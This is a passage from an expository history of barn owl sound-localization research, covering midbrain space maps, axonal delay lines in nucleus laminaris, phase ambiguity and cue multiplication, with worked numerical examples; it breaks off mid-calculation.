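The coil recorded horizontal and vertical direction separately, so Knudsen and Konishi could then investigate which cue the owl used for each. For pure tones, the horizontal error was about the same from 1 to 8 kHz, but the vertical error rose steeply below 4 kHz. When they then removed the ruff, the curved wall of stiff feathers around the owl's face, the owls still judged horizontal direction accurately but could no longer judge height.

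Plugging the right ear made the owls face below and to the left of the sound, and plugging the left ear made them face above and to the right. This fits Konishi's earlier strike tests, in which an owl with its right ear plugged landed short of the target, as if it had aimed too low, and one with its left ear plugged tended to land beyond it.

The asymmetry of the ears explains these errors. According to Haresign and Moiseff, the left side of the ruff collects sound best from below the horizon and the right side from above it. A sound that is louder in the left ear therefore seems to come from below, and a plug in the right ear makes every sound relatively louder in the left. The ruff reflects sound well only above about 4 kHz, which explains why owls judge height poorly at lower frequencies. Coles and Guppy (1988), in *Directional hearing in the barn owl (Tyto alba)*, later measured a vertical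 difference of 26 degrees between the directions in which the two ears are most sensitive.

In 1979, Knudsen and Konishi concluded that the owl judges height by comparing the spectrum of the sound at the two ears. They had not yet settled on a single cue for horizontal direction, and thought the owl used both this comparison and the difference in when the sound began at each ear. For a continuous sound, which has no beginning to compare, they expected the owl to rely on the spectrum and judge horizontal direction less precisely. Jeffress's circuit, by contrast, compares the timing of every cycle for as long as the sound lasts.

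### A map that the ear does not supply

While these behavioural tests were under way, Knudsen and Konishi were recording from single neurons in the owl's auditory midbrain, which corresponds to the inferior colliculus in mammals. They moved a loudspeaker around the owl's head and noted the positions from which a sound made each neuron fire. These positions make up the neuron's receptive field. Vision researchers map receptive fields in much the same way, by moving a spot of light across the visual field.

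In 1978 they reported that neurons along the front and outer edges of this midbrain nucleus each responded only to sounds from one limited region of space. That region stayed much the same when they changed the loudness or type of sound. Neighbouring neurons responded to neighbouring regions, so together they formed a map of the space around the owl. One direction across the tissue corresponded to horizontal position and another to height. Elsewhere in the nucleus, neurons were arranged by the frequency they responded to best, and most were much less selective for location.

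Neurons in the visual system can preserve the retina's map of space by keeping their connections in order. The cochlea sorts sound by frequency and has no map of space to pass on. Suppose a source of 6 kHz sound moves from 20 degrees left of the owl to 20 degrees right. The same fibres, those tuned to 6 kHz, are active in both ears before and after the move, but the relation between the two ears changes. On the spherical formula, the sound first reaches the left ear about 45 µs before the right, and after the move it reaches the right ear first by the same interval. No single fibre carries this information, so neurons further along must compare the signals from the two ears and then sort the results by position.

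The review *Computational maps in the brain* (1987) defines maps of this kind as arrays in which the tuning of neighbouring neurons varies systematically. According to the review, the owl's map of space receives its input from separate maps of time and intensity differences. Each neuron is broadly tuned compared with the range of the whole map, so a single sound activates many neurons, and the peak of their activity marks the sound's location.

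The 1978 discovery showed that the owl's brain represents a sound's direction by the location of the active neurons, as Jeffress had proposed for people. The owl's map also includes height, which his model cannot represent. The discovery did not test his mechanism, because the midbrain lies several synapses beyond the neurons that first compare the signals from the two ears. A map there could arise from rows of coincidence detectors with delay lines, or from some other circuit whose output later neurons arrange by direction.

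### Separating the cues with earphones

When a loudspeaker moves, the ITD and the ILD usually change together. Earphones let an experimenter change one and hold the other constant. Andrew Moiseff and Konishi used earphones in 1981 to test midbrain neurons and the behaviour of awake owls. An owl that heard the same sound slightly earlier in one ear turned its head towards that side, and turned further for longer delays. Neurons in the map responded to particular ITDs, and a neuron's preferred ITD matched the horizontal position of its receptive field.

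They also measured how the ITD at an owl's ears changes with the position of a source. Haresign and Moiseff report that the relation resembles the spherical formula, which is nearly a straight line from one side of the head to the other. For a head 45 millimetres across, the formula gives a maximum of about 168 µs. They treat estimates based on the head alone as a lower limit, because the feathers lengthen the path. According to Coles and Guppy, Knudsen calculated in 1980 that owls make accurate judgements from differences as small as 4 µs. By the same formula, 4 µs corresponds to slightly less than two degrees near the midline, which is consistent with the errors in the head turns.

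The 1981 experiments dealt with horizontal localization. The first evidence that ILDs indicate height came from owls with plugged ears or missing ruffs, and from acoustic measurements. In 1980, Knudsen and Konishi also found that plugging an ear shifted the receptive fields of midbrain neurons, much as it shifted the owl's aim. In work published in 1989, Moiseff varied both cues through earphones and found that the ITD mainly controlled how far an owl turned to the side and the ILD how far it looked up or down. But Coles and Guppy describe this division between the two cues as the accepted view before then, citing Konishi's 1983 review.

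Coles and Guppy were not sure the account was complete. Air passages connect an owl's middle ears, so sound might reach both sides of each eardrum. The eardrum's movement would then depend on the sound's direction before any neuron compared signals from the two ears. Payne had worried about this, and Moiseff and Konishi had looked for such an effect and found none. Coles and Guppy recorded voltages from the cochlea and found that, between 3 and 9 kHz, its sensitivity to direction differed from what microphones in the ear canal had indicated. If they are right, part of the difference between the ears arises inside the head. The brain would still have to compare the two ears' signals, but measurements made outside the eardrum would not show exactly what it compares.

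### Where the owl programme got its questions

McAlpine and Grothe write that the owl work was "initiated from an ethological perspective", ethology being the study of animals' natural behaviour. Konishi's recollections support this. *Neuroethology of Acoustic Prey Localization in the Barn Owl* (Konishi, 1983) begins with a 1971 conference at which Kenneth Roeder and Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, spoke. Roeder studied the nervous systems behind insect behaviour and had worked with Payne on how moths hear. Konishi recalls Roeder's remark that he studied behaviour under the skin and Tinbergen outside it. Konishi writes that in the owl work "we moved freely across the interface between behavior and neurophysiology". Several times, the group's findings in neurons suggested an experiment on behaviour, which then suggested new recordings.

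Konishi's 1973 article discusses several theories of sound localization but does not list Jeffress among its references. Neither does his 1983 chapter, but that omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because 11 of the chapter's 13 references are to work by Konishi, Knudsen and their colleagues. Konishi may well have known the model by then, since it was already the leading account of human binaural hearing and he had moved to the California Institute of Technology, where Jeffress had spent his year's leave in the 1940s. But one of the chapter's other two references is H. K. Hartline's 1938 paper on single fibres of the optic nerve, which applied the idea of a receptive field to vision. The search for neurons with receptive fields in auditory space seems to owe more to research on vision than to Jeffress.

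The owl researchers did have theories. Payne's idea about loudness led him to map the sensitivity of the owl's ears. Konishi based his tone experiments on the duplex theory, and Payne's and Pumphrey's theories led him to test what an owl can do without moving its head. Some of these theories were useful even though they were wrong, or wrong for owls. But they concerned which cues the owl uses and how its ears provide them, and none described a circuit of neurons that could measure a delay of a few microseconds.

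That question became pressing only after Moiseff and Konishi had found neurons tuned to particular ITDs. Nothing in Konishi's accounts from 1973 and 1983 suggests that Jeffress's model prompted the behavioural tests, the search for the map or the earphone experiments. The model's clear influence on the owl work began after those experiments, when the group traced the timing signal from the midbrain down to the brainstem, where the inputs from the two ears first meet. Ashida and Carr (2011) note in *Sound localization* that the first anatomical and physiological reports of ITD maps in the owl appeared only after Jeffress's death.

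## Tracing the owl's delay lines, 1983 to 1990

To find out where neurons in the owl's midbrain map get their sensitivity to ITDs, Konishi's group traced the timing signal back towards the ears. Between 1983 and 1990 they identified the nucleus that first compares the signals from the two ears, and measured the delays in the axons that enter it. Edwin Rubel's group had already, in 1975, linked the same nucleus in chickens to Jeffress's theory.

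### Two pathways from each ear

An auditory nerve fibre divides soon after it enters a bird's brainstem. One branch runs to a cluster of cells called nucleus magnocellularis and the other to a second cluster, nucleus angularis. In both branches, the timing of the spikes follows the phase of the sound wave, and their number rises with the sound's level.

In 1984 Sullivan and Konishi recorded from single neurons in both nuclei of the barn owl and found that each passes on mainly one kind of information. Neurons in nucleus magnocellularis phase-locked well to high-frequency tones, but their firing rates changed little with sound level. Those in nucleus angularis hardly phase-locked, but their firing rates rose with sound level over a wide range. A year earlier, Moiseff and Konishi had found a similar split nearer the midbrain, with cells sensitive to ITDs in one relay nucleus and cells sensitive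 to ILDs in another. Wang et al. (2017) cite these papers as evidence that barn owls process time and intensity in separate pathways, and add that chickens have a third pathway for very low frequencies.

This separation suits a circuit of coincidence detectors. A coincidence detector fires more when its inputs fire more, so it could respond as strongly to a loud sound whose signals reach it out of step as to a quiet one whose signals arrive together. If the inputs fire at much the same rate however loud the sound is, the detector's output depends mostly on timing.

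The synapses in nucleus magnocellularis also help preserve timing. According to Burger and Rubel's *Encoding of Interaural Timing for Binaural Hearing* (2008), each cell there receives only two to four nerve fibres. Each fibre ends in a large terminal that partly wraps around the cell body and releases transmitter at many sites at once, so a spike in the fibre triggers one in the cell promptly and reliably. Carr and Soares put the upper limit of phase locking at about 8 kHz in barn owls, compared with 4 to 6 kHz in most other birds and mammals studied (*Evolutionary Convergence and Shared Computational Principles in the Auditory System*, 2002).

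### Silencing one pathway at a time

Recordings can show what information a nucleus contains, but not whether later neurons use it. Terry Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi tested this in 1984. They measured how a neuron in the midbrain map responded to ITDs and ILDs, then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that temporarily stops neurons from firing, into one of the nuclei that receive the auditory nerve.

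When they silenced nucleus magnocellularis, the midbrain neurons lost their sensitivity to ITDs, as Carr and Soares report, but still responded to ILDs. Silencing nucleus angularis disturbed the response to ILDs but not to ITDs. The experiment needed both injections to show that lidocaine had not merely weakened everything that came from one ear, which should have reduced both kinds of sensitivity each time.

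The result also counts against Payne's 1971 suggestion that a level difference works partly by making neurons respond sooner to the louder ear. If the midbrain neurons got their sensitivity to level that way, they should have lost it along with the timing pathway.

The experiment did not show where the brain compares signals from the two ears, but nucleus laminaris was the obvious candidate because of its anatomy. Each neuron in nucleus magnocellularis responds to only one ear, and its axon splits and runs to nucleus laminaris on both sides of the brain. Signals from the two ears first meet there in the timing pathway. If Jeffress's circuit existed in birds, the axons entering nucleus laminaris should be its delay lines and the cells inside its coincidence detectors.

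### Ordered branches in the chicken

In 1975 Thomas Parks and Rubel described how the chicken's nucleus magnocellularis connects to its nucleus laminaris. According to Burger and Rubel, Parks and Rubel were the first to suggest that the axons from the opposite side of the brain might form a delay line of the kind Jeffress proposed. S. R. Young and Rubel then traced individual axons and published the results in 1983.

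The chicken's nucleus laminaris is easier to study than the owl's because most of it is a sheet one cell thick. Each cell has one set of dendrites above its body and another below. The cells' preferred frequency changes along one direction of the sheet. Cells that share a preferred frequency form a row roughly at right angles to that direction, running from the middle of the brain towards the side. Wang, Sanchez and Rubel (2010), in *Nucleus Laminaris*, estimate that a single axon from nucleus magnocellularis contacts 20 to 35 cells, all within one frequency band.

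Young and Rubel found that the two branches of the same axon differ greatly in shape. The branch that stays on its own side of the brain divides so that the paths to all the cells in the row are equally long. The branch that crosses the brain runs along the underside of the row from the middle outwards, giving off one twig after another, so the path from the opposite ear is longer for cells further out.

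In the usual drawing of Jeffress's model, the delays from the two ears change in opposite directions. The chicken has a graded delay from one ear only, but this is enough to give cells different best ITDs, because a cell's best ITD depends on the difference between the two delays. Cells near the middle of the brain should prefer sounds from straight ahead, and cells further out should prefer sounds from the opposite side, so the left and right nuclei would each cover one side of space.

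The drawings showed the order of the delays but not their size, because an axon's length alone does not determine how long a spike takes to travel along it. Cramer and Rubel (2016) report in *Glial Cell Contributions to Auditory Brainstem Development* that the crossing branch in the chicken is about twice as long as the other. At 4 metres per second, one extra millimetre would delay a spike by 250 µs, more than the largest ITD that the spherical formula gives for a barn owl's head. A mismatch of that size would make every cell prefer an ITD that never occurs in nature. The chicken avoids much of this mismatch because the two branches differ in thickness and in the spacing of the gaps in their insulation, both of which affect speed. Researchers measured these differences only decades after Young and Rubel's study.

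Overholt and colleagues in 1992, and Joseph and Hyson in 1993, measured the delays in chickens directly by electrically stimulating the axons from each side in live slices of chick brainstem. As Burger and Rubel describe the results, the response to the same-side axons arrived after the same delay all along a row, while the response to the crossing axons arrived later the further out the electrode was. The cells responded best when the timing of the two stimuli made up for this difference. Yamada and Kuba (2022), in *Cellular Strategies for Frequency-Dependent Computation of Interaural Time Difference*, still describe the crossing axons as the chicken's delay lines.

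### A map of phase in the owl

The owl's nucleus laminaris is several hundred micrometres thick (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre), and its cells are scattered throughout it. Recording from single cells there is difficult because a tone produces a strong field potential, the neurophonic, that follows the sound's waveform. Ashida and Carr explain that the neurophonic can reach the millivolt range and drown out the cells' unusually small spikes.

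In 1986 Sullivan and Konishi used this interfering signal as their measurement. They played tones to both ears, varied the phase difference between the ears, and found the one that produced the largest field potential. They then moved the electrode deeper and repeated the test. This phase difference shifted steadily with depth, as expected if the nucleus contains a map.

They called it a map of phase difference because delays that differ by a whole cycle produce the same phase difference in a pure tone, and a cycle at 5 kHz lasts only 200 µs.

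Later work attributes most of the field potential to the incoming axons or their synapses, so it is a good guide to the delays but not to how the cells respond. Suppose the axons from each ear produce a sine wave of the same size near the electrode. The sum of the two waves is twice as large as either one if they are in step, and about 1.4 times as large if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. If they are half a cycle apart, they cancel. The field potential would therefore depend on the ITD even if no cell in the nucleus detected coincidences. Sullivan and Konishi had strong evidence that the relative timing of the two inputs changes steadily through the nucleus, but only indirect evidence that the cells' best ITDs do too.

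### Recording from the axons themselves

Catherine Carr and Konishi measured the delays by recording from inside single axons in nucleus laminaris with fine glass pipettes and noting the phase at which each axon fired in response to a tone. They also stained some of the axons with the enzyme horseradish peroxidase and reconstructed their paths under a microscope. They published a first account in 1988 and the full study two years later in Carr and Konishi (1990), *A Circuit for Detection of Interaural Time Differences in the Brain Stem*.

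The inputs from the two ears enter the owl's nucleus laminaris from opposite faces. Axons from the same side of the brain enter at the top and travel down, while axons from the other side enter at the bottom and travel up. They reach the nucleus unbranched, divide several times at its edge and end inside it, according to McColgan, Liu and colleagues (2017) in *Dipolar extracellular potentials generated by axonal projections*. The two sets interleave inside the nucleus. Neighbouring axons respond to the same frequencies, so a cell can compare inputs of the same frequency from the two ears.

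In both sets, spikes arrived later the further the axon had travelled from its point of entry. The delay grew by 160 µs over the 700 µm depth of the nucleus, which gives a speed of about 4.4 metres per second. This is within the 3 to 5 metres per second that Carr and Konishi estimated.

That is slow for an axon with an insulating sheath of myelin, but the slowness is useful because at 7 metres per second, the speed in one set of gerbil axons, a spike would cross the nucleus in only 100 µs. Carr and Konishi suggested that spikes travel slowly here because the gaps in the myelin, called nodes, are close together, and the axon takes time to renew the spike at each one. The nodes in nucleus laminaris are only about 60 µm apart, so a spike passes about 12 of them as it crosses, taking an average of about 14 µs from one to the next.

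The delay covered the same 160 µs range at every frequency tested, from 4 to 7.5 kHz. That fits a delay caused by signals travelling along an axon, because a delay equal to a fixed fraction of the sound's cycle would shrink from 160 µs at 4 kHz to 85 µs at 7.5 kHz.

Phase is ambiguous in these measurements too. At 7.5 kHz a cycle lasts 133 µs, so an axon delayed by 160 µs fires at the same phase as one delayed by 27 µs. Readings at intermediate depths can resolve the ambiguity by showing that the phase advances steadily through a full cycle.

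McColgan and colleagues later obtained a similar speed using a row of electrodes across the whole nucleus, which let them follow the response to a single click at every depth. When the clicks were in the opposite ear, the response arrived later towards the top, as expected if the axons carrying signals from that ear enter from below. They fitted a model of the axons to 26 recordings from three owls, and the fitted speed was 4.0 metres per second in the example they describe in detail. The fit was only moderate, with an average R² of 0.56, and the model assumed a constant speed, although earlier work had found different speeds in the core and the edges of the nucleus.

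The direction of these axons also bears on a disagreement about the 1986 map. Near the top of the nucleus, spikes from the same-side ear have just arrived, while those from the opposite ear have crossed the full depth, so cells there should prefer sounds that reach the opposite ear first. Ashida and Carr draw the map this way, with the far opposite side at the top and straight ahead at the bottom. But Burger and Rubel write that in Sullivan and Konishi's recordings the preferred ITD moved towards the opposite ear as the electrode went down. They describe the electrode's path as oblique, and sideways movement across the nucleus might explain the difference.

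### The cells as coincidence detectors

Carr and Konishi also recorded from cells in nucleus laminaris and repeated Goldberg and Brown's test, comparing a cell's responses to sound in each ear alone. In many cells the two inputs arrived at different times, and a cell fired most when the ITD cancelled that difference.

Compared with a tone in one ear alone, a tone in both ears roughly doubled the number of spikes a cell fired at a favourable ITD and greatly reduced it at an unfavourable one.

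The multiplication formula for Jeffress's model predicts this pattern if the axons from a silent ear keep firing at random. The input from the ear that hears the tone is 1 + cos(2πft), as before, and the input from the silent ear is a constant 1. The average product is then 1.0, midway between the 1.5 for two inputs in step and the 0.5 for two inputs half a cycle apart. Random firing is a reasonable assumption for birds, because Warchol and Dallos (1990) report in *Neural coding in the chick cochlear nucleus* that cells in the chick's nucleus magnocellularis fire at a high rate without any sound. The owl's cells exceeded the formula's factor of 1.5, probably in part because their inputs phase-lock more sharply than a cosine.

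The cell's membrane may also contribute. In a computer model that Carr and Soares describe, badly timed inputs from one ear open potassium channels, which drain away the current from the other ear and stop the cell from reaching its threshold.

Each detector in the owl receives input from 100 to 300 axons, according to Ashida and Carr, compared with two in Jeffress's drawing. If the axons' timing errors are independent, averaging over n axons reduces the error by a factor of √n, which is 10 for 100 axons and about 17 for 300. This helps explain how a circuit built from imprecise spikes can separate delays of a few microseconds.

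The dog recordings had also supported coincidence detection, but they could not show what produced the delay. Carr and Konishi recorded from both the cells and the axons that supply them, so they could show that the delay grew along those axons inside the nucleus.

### How the delays compare with the owl's head

The 160 µs is the delay along one set of axons. A cell's best ITD depends on the difference between the delays along two sets that run in opposite directions, so it changes with depth twice as fast as either delay. The table shows the delays within the nucleus if conduction speed is constant. A positive difference means the cell responds most when the sound reaches the opposite ear first.

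| Position in nucleus laminaris | Delay from same-side ear (µs) | Delay from opposite ear (µs) | Difference (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 160 | +160 |
| One quarter down | 40 | 120 | +80 |
| Middle | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Three quarters down | 120 | 40 | −80 |
| Bottom | 160 | 0 | −160 |

The differences span 320 µs. If the axons from one ear take longer to reach the nucleus, every value in the last column shifts by the same amount, but the span does not change.

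Carr and Konishi write that the 160 µs range corresponds to the ITDs available to the owl. The spherical formula gives an ITD of about 168 µs for a source directly to one side, or a range of 336 µs from one side to the other, and the feathers increase both somewhat. So the delay along one set of axons roughly matches the range of ITDs for one side of space, and the difference in delay between the two sets roughly matches the range for both sides.

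If the nucleus on each side of the brain covers only the range from straight ahead to the far opposite side, as Ashida and Carr's diagram shows, it needs about half of the 320 µs. The rest would make some phase differences occur at more than one depth, because 320 µs contains 1.3 cycles at 4 kHz, where a cycle lasts 250 µs, and 2.4 cycles at 7.5 kHz, where it lasts 133 µs. According to Burger and Rubel, Carr and Konishi often recorded the same phase difference more than once as an electrode passed through the nucleus.

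Carr and Konishi suggested that the owl's nucleus laminaris contains many copies of the map side by side, each running from top to bottom. The chicken has a single map that runs from the middle of the brain outwards. In the owl, as in the chicken, the crossing axons reach the cells nearest the middle first, so the owl may have a second source of delay besides the one Carr and Konishi measured.

### Which predictions the owl confirmed

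By 1990 the owl had provided uneven evidence for the separate claims of Jeffress's model.

| Claim of the model | Finding in the owl by 1990 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs phase-lock | Axons entering nucleus laminaris fired in phase with tones of 4 to 7.5 kHz | Shown directly |
| Cells detect coincidences | Responses to each ear alone predicted the best ITD, and badly timed inputs reduced firing | Shown in the cells' spikes; how the inputs combine inside the cell was inferred |
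| Axonal delays are graded in space | Spikes arrived later with distance, in opposite directions for the two ears | Shown directly |
| Best ITD is the same at every frequency | Axons tuned to different frequencies covered the same 160 µs | Inferred for individual cells |
| Best ITDs cover the physiological range in each frequency band | The axons supplied enough delay at each frequency | Inferred from the axons |
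| The nucleus contains a map | Field potentials and axonal delays changed steadily with depth | Inferred for the cells |
| The brain reads direction from the most active cell | The midbrain has a map of space, but nobody had altered activity in nucleus laminaris to see whether the owl turned elsewhere | Not tested |

Carr and Konishi stated that the axons work as delay lines and the cells as coincidence detectors, but wrote only that their findings "suggest" a map of ITDs in each frequency band. They gave three reasons for inferring the map: the orderly delays, the match between one-ear responses and best ITDs, and the pattern of connections from nucleus laminaris to the midbrain. Twenty-one years later, Ashida and Carr cited the same work as demonstrating the map.

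Researchers who argue that mammals work differently still accept the owl's delay lines. McAlpine and Grothe, for example, describe the ordered axonal delays in the barn owl as demonstrated. Physics Today's *Inhibition in the Brain Plays a Key Role in Sound Localization* (2002), a report on gerbil experiments that challenged the model, also cites the chicken and owl studies as physical evidence of delay lines. It adds that some researchers found similar evidence from cats less convincing.

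### The methods and when they arrived

Most of the techniques were old by the 1980s. Doctors had used lidocaine since the late 1940s, and physiologists had recorded from inside neurons with glass pipettes since about 1950. Field-potential recordings and Goldberg and Brown's comparison of phases were in use by the end of the 1960s.

The ability to stain a chosen axon was newer. The silver stain that Camillo Golgi introduced in 1873 shows whole neurons in great detail, but it stains a few cells at random and works poorly on axons with myelin. Horseradish peroxidase came into use as a tracer in 1971, when Kristensson and Olsson injected it into a rat's calf muscle and found it in the spinal neurons that control the muscle. The first study to trace a connection within the brain followed in 1972, according to *Neuroanatomical tract-tracing techniques that did go viral*. A large injection of the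 enzyme reveals which regions connect, but it stains many neurons at once, so their branches are hard to tell apart.

In 1976 several laboratories reported injecting the enzyme into a single neuron through the pipette they had used to record from it. Researchers could then see the branches of the same cell whose spikes they had recorded. Young and Rubel's study of the chicken appeared seven years later, in 1983, and Carr and Konishi's first report on the owl followed in 1988.

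Konishi's group also had to find out where to use these methods. They were led to nucleus laminaris by owl behaviour, the midbrain map, the earphone tests and the silencing experiment. Parks and Rubel had used only anatomy to propose delay lines there, three years before Knudsen and Konishi reported the owl's map of space.

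## Completing and correcting the owl's circuit, 1986 to 2026

The owl's nucleus laminaris has working delay lines and coincidence detectors, but its most active cell does not show where a sound comes from. Owls use ITDs at several kilohertz, where one cycle is shorter than the full range of ITDs their heads produce, so two or more cells in the same frequency band can respond equally strongly to a single source. Konishi's group found that the owl resolves this ambiguity in the midbrain, and later work changed other parts of Jeffress's account.

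### Telling the true delay from its repeats

Suppose a sound reaches the owl's right ear 50 µs before the left. The source is then about 22 degrees to the right, by the spherical formula for a head 45 millimetres across. If the sound is a 5 kHz tone, it repeats every 200 µs, so a cell with a best ITD of −150 µs fires as much as one with a best ITD of +50 µs, although −150 µs corresponds to a source about 76 degrees to the left. A 7 kHz tone repeats every 143 µs, so the false match is at −93 µs, or about 43 degrees to the left.

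As in the five-cell example, adding the responses to both tones favours the true delay. The table uses the earlier formula for an ideal detector and gives each output as a percentage of its maximum.

| Cell's best ITD (µs) | 5 kHz tone | 7 kHz tone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −50 | 33 | 56 | 45 |
| −93 | 59 | 100 | 80 |
| −113 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| −150 | 100 | 40 | 70 |

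Only the cell at +50 µs responds fully to both tones. But the average still has a second peak near −113 µs, at 84 per cent of the first, so two frequencies weaken the false match without removing it.

Takahashi and Konishi reported this effect in the midbrain map in 1986. When they played a pure tone, a neuron responded about equally at several ITDs one cycle apart. When they played noise, which contains many frequencies, the neuron responded much more strongly at one ITD than at the others. *The representation of sound localization cues in the barn owl's inferior colliculus* (Singheiser, Gutfreund and Wagner, 2012) places the pooling at the last step before the map. Timing signals first reach the core of the central part of this midbrain nucleus, then cross to the lateral shell on the other side of the brain, and then go to the external part, which contains the map. Cells in the core and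 shell respond to narrow frequency bands and their responses remain ambiguous, while cells in the map respond to much broader bands.

Pooling works only if a map cell collects inputs that share the same true delay. Wagner, Takahashi and Konishi found a suitable arrangement in 1987. They moved an electrode through the central nucleus at right angles to its frequency layers, recording from cells tuned to one frequency after another. Each cell responded equally well to several ITDs, but one ITD was common to the whole column.

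The common ITD is the slope of the line when each cell's preferred phase difference is plotted against frequency. In the example, 50 µs is 0.25 of a cycle at 5 kHz and 0.35 of a cycle at 7 kHz. The phase rises by 0.10 of a cycle over 2000 Hz, and 0.10 / 2000 is 50 µs. Different columns have different common ITDs, and together they cover the owl's whole auditory space. However, Wagner's team recorded from the cells one at a time, and Singheiser and colleagues list as an open question whether the cells of a column act together.

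How wide a band does the owl need? For noise with equal energy across a bandwidth B centred on frequency f, the ideal detector's average output is

C = 1 + ½ cos(2πfd) × sin(πBd) / (πBd)

where d is the mismatch between the ITD and the cell's internal delay. For a band 1 kHz wide centred on 6 kHz, the largest false peak is 98.5 per cent of the true one. For a band 3 kHz wide, it is 88 per cent. Kourosh Saberi and colleagues tested owls with noise of different bandwidths in 1999. The birds turned towards the false direction when the band was narrow and towards the true one when it was wide enough. These head turns and recordings from midbrain neurons both indicated that the owl needs at least 3 kHz.

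A false peak at 88 per cent of the true one would still be a problem, but the map cells reduce it further. When Peña and Konishi recorded from inside these cells, they found that the true and false peaks differed more in number of spikes than in voltage. A threshold increases the difference in this way. If a cell fires in proportion to how far its input exceeds 1.2 units, the true peak of 1.50 leaves 0.30 and the false peak of 1.32 leaves 0.12, so the false peak falls from 88 to about 40 per cent of the true one.

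Inhibition suppresses the false peaks too. In 1991 Fujita and Konishi applied bicuculline, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA, to cells in the map. The cells then responded to the false ITDs as well as the true one.

### Multiplying the two cues

A cell in the owl's map responds to a particular combination of ITD and ILD, and so to sound from one horizontal position and height. The simplest way to combine the two cues would be to add them. Suppose each cue contributes 3 units when it has the cell's preferred value and 1 unit when it does not.

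| Cues at the preferred value | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 9 |
| One | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

If the cell adds its inputs, a sound from the correct horizontal direction but the wrong height produces two thirds of the strongest response, so the cell responds along a cross-shaped region of space. If the cell multiplies them, the same sound produces only one third, and the cell responds mostly to sounds from where the arms of the cross meet.

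Spike counts cannot show whether the owl's brain adds or multiplies the ITD and ILD signals. A cell that added them would fire only when both cues were right if its threshold were high enough, so its spikes would look like the result of multiplication. Peña and Konishi therefore measured the voltage inside cells of the map while playing noise through earphones in many combinations of ITD and ILD, in *Auditory spatial receptive fields created by multiplication* (2001).

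In the example, changing the ILD from wrong to right adds 2 units to the sum whatever the ITD is, but it adds 6 units to the product if the ITD is right and 2 if it is wrong. With multiplication, then, the ITD scales the curve relating the response to the ILD, whereas with addition it moves the whole curve up or down. Peña and Konishi found that multiplication fitted the voltages better.

Some combinations of cues drove the voltage below its resting level. A product of two positive numbers cannot be negative, so the formula also needs a constant offset, and the fit does not mean that a cell multiplies exactly. The recordings also did not show where the multiplication first takes place, because earlier cells could have multiplied the inputs before they reached the map cells. In 2007 Fischer, Peña and Konishi recorded spikes in the lateral shell, where the timing and level pathways first meet,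 and found that multiplication described 61 per cent of the responses well.

The order of the operations matters too. An ITD is nearly the same at every frequency, but the ILD produced by a source at a given height varies with frequency. In 2009, Fischer, Anderson and Peña proposed a model in which the brain multiplies the two cues within each frequency band before adding the results and applying a threshold. In this model, the map can represent several sources at once. They suggested that properties of single cells and of the network both contribute to the computation, but the biological mechanism is less certain than the arithmetic.

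### A voltage that follows the sound

By 1990, recordings of spikes in nucleus laminaris had shown that its cells detect coincidences, but nobody had seen how the inputs combine inside them. Kazuo Funabiki, Go Ashida and Konishi recorded the voltage inside these cells in living owls and published the results in *Computation of interaural time difference in the owl's coincidence detector neurons* (2011).

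When both ears heard a tone, the cell's average voltage rose and stayed up while the tone lasted. A ripple on top of it followed the waveform of the sound, and the three researchers called this ripple the sound analogue potential. The ITD hardly affected the average voltage, but it changed the size of the ripple, and the cell fired faster when the ripple was larger.

The large number of inputs explains the ripple. Franken, Bremen and Joris (2014), in *Coincidence detection in the medial superior olive*, put the number at about 45 to 150 axons from each ear. If 100 axons from one ear each fire 250 times a second, about five spikes arrive in every cycle of a 5 kHz tone. Each spike adds a small, brief voltage. Because the spikes are phase-locked, these voltages bunch at the same point in each cycle and add up to a ripple at the tone's frequency.

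The waves from the two ears then add or cancel, as in the field potential that Sullivan and Konishi measured in 1986. With a 5 kHz tone, the ripple is largest when the inputs arrive in step and disappears when they are 100 µs apart. The same number of spikes reaches the cell in each case, so the average voltage stays the same. Because the new recordings came from inside the cells, the team could relate the ripple to the cells' firing.

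In Jeffress's drawing, the cell fires when a spike from one ear meets a spike from the other. The owl's cell instead responds to how well two continuous waves line up, so it compares phase more than it counts pairs of spikes. The delay lines still determine which ITD aligns the waves. Detecting the match this way requires each small voltage produced by the synapses to fade within a fraction of a 200 µs cycle, or the ripple smears out. Franken and colleagues cite a computer model of the owl's cell in which slower synapses shrank the ripple and lowered the firing rate.

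Mammals may be closer to Jeffress's model on this point. Franken and colleagues fed spike trains recorded from cats into a simulated detector with up to ten inputs from each ear. When the time window for coincidences was narrow, the detector usually fired at realistic rates only if two or three coinciding spikes could trigger it, which is much nearer to the pair Jeffress imagined.

Individual cells in the owl's nucleus laminaris are also noisy, and a reliable estimate of a cell's response to an ITD requires averaging over repeated sounds. Singheiser and colleagues report that a single presentation is enough in the midbrain core, so the brain must remove much of the noise between the two stages.

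### Why owls turn too little

Owls consistently stop short when they turn towards a sound source far to the side. If they read their midbrain map as a simple place code, they should turn as accurately towards such a source as towards one near the front, apart from random error. Brian Fischer and José Luis Peña offered an explanation for the undershoot in *Owl's behavior and neural representation predicted by Bayesian inference* (2011).

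Bayesian inference combines uncertain evidence with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before the evidence arrives. Fischer and Peña gave their model owl a noisy ITD and a prior that favours sources near the front. The best estimate then falls between straight ahead and the direction the ITD indicates.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is a bell curve centred straight ahead with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and that the noise in the evidence has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. (These numbers do not come from the owl.) The best estimate is then the indicated direction multiplied by 25² / (25² + 10²), or 0.86. The estimate is 8.6 degrees for a source at 10 degrees, an error of 1.4 degrees, and 52 degrees for a source at 60 degrees, an error of 8. The real effect should be stronger at the side, because the ITD changes less per degree there and the same timing noise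 creates more uncertainty about the angle.

An owl loses little if it underestimates how far to the side a sound is, because it can turn again, but it needs to be accurate near the front when it strikes. Fischer and Peña argued that a bias towards the front gives it that accuracy but causes errors for sounds further to the side.

They also showed how the map could produce the bias without a separate calculation. Suppose the brain averages the preferred directions of all the active cells, weighting each cell by its firing rate, a method called a population vector. The map contains more cells for the region within 20 degrees of straight ahead than for other regions of the same size, as Knudsen and Konishi had reported in 1978. The extra cells pull the average towards the front.

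A small example shows the pull. A sound comes from 60 degrees to the right. Two cells prefer that direction and fire 10 spikes each. Four cells prefer 40 degrees and one prefers 80 degrees, and each of these five fires 5 spikes. The most active cells indicate 60 degrees, but the weighted average is

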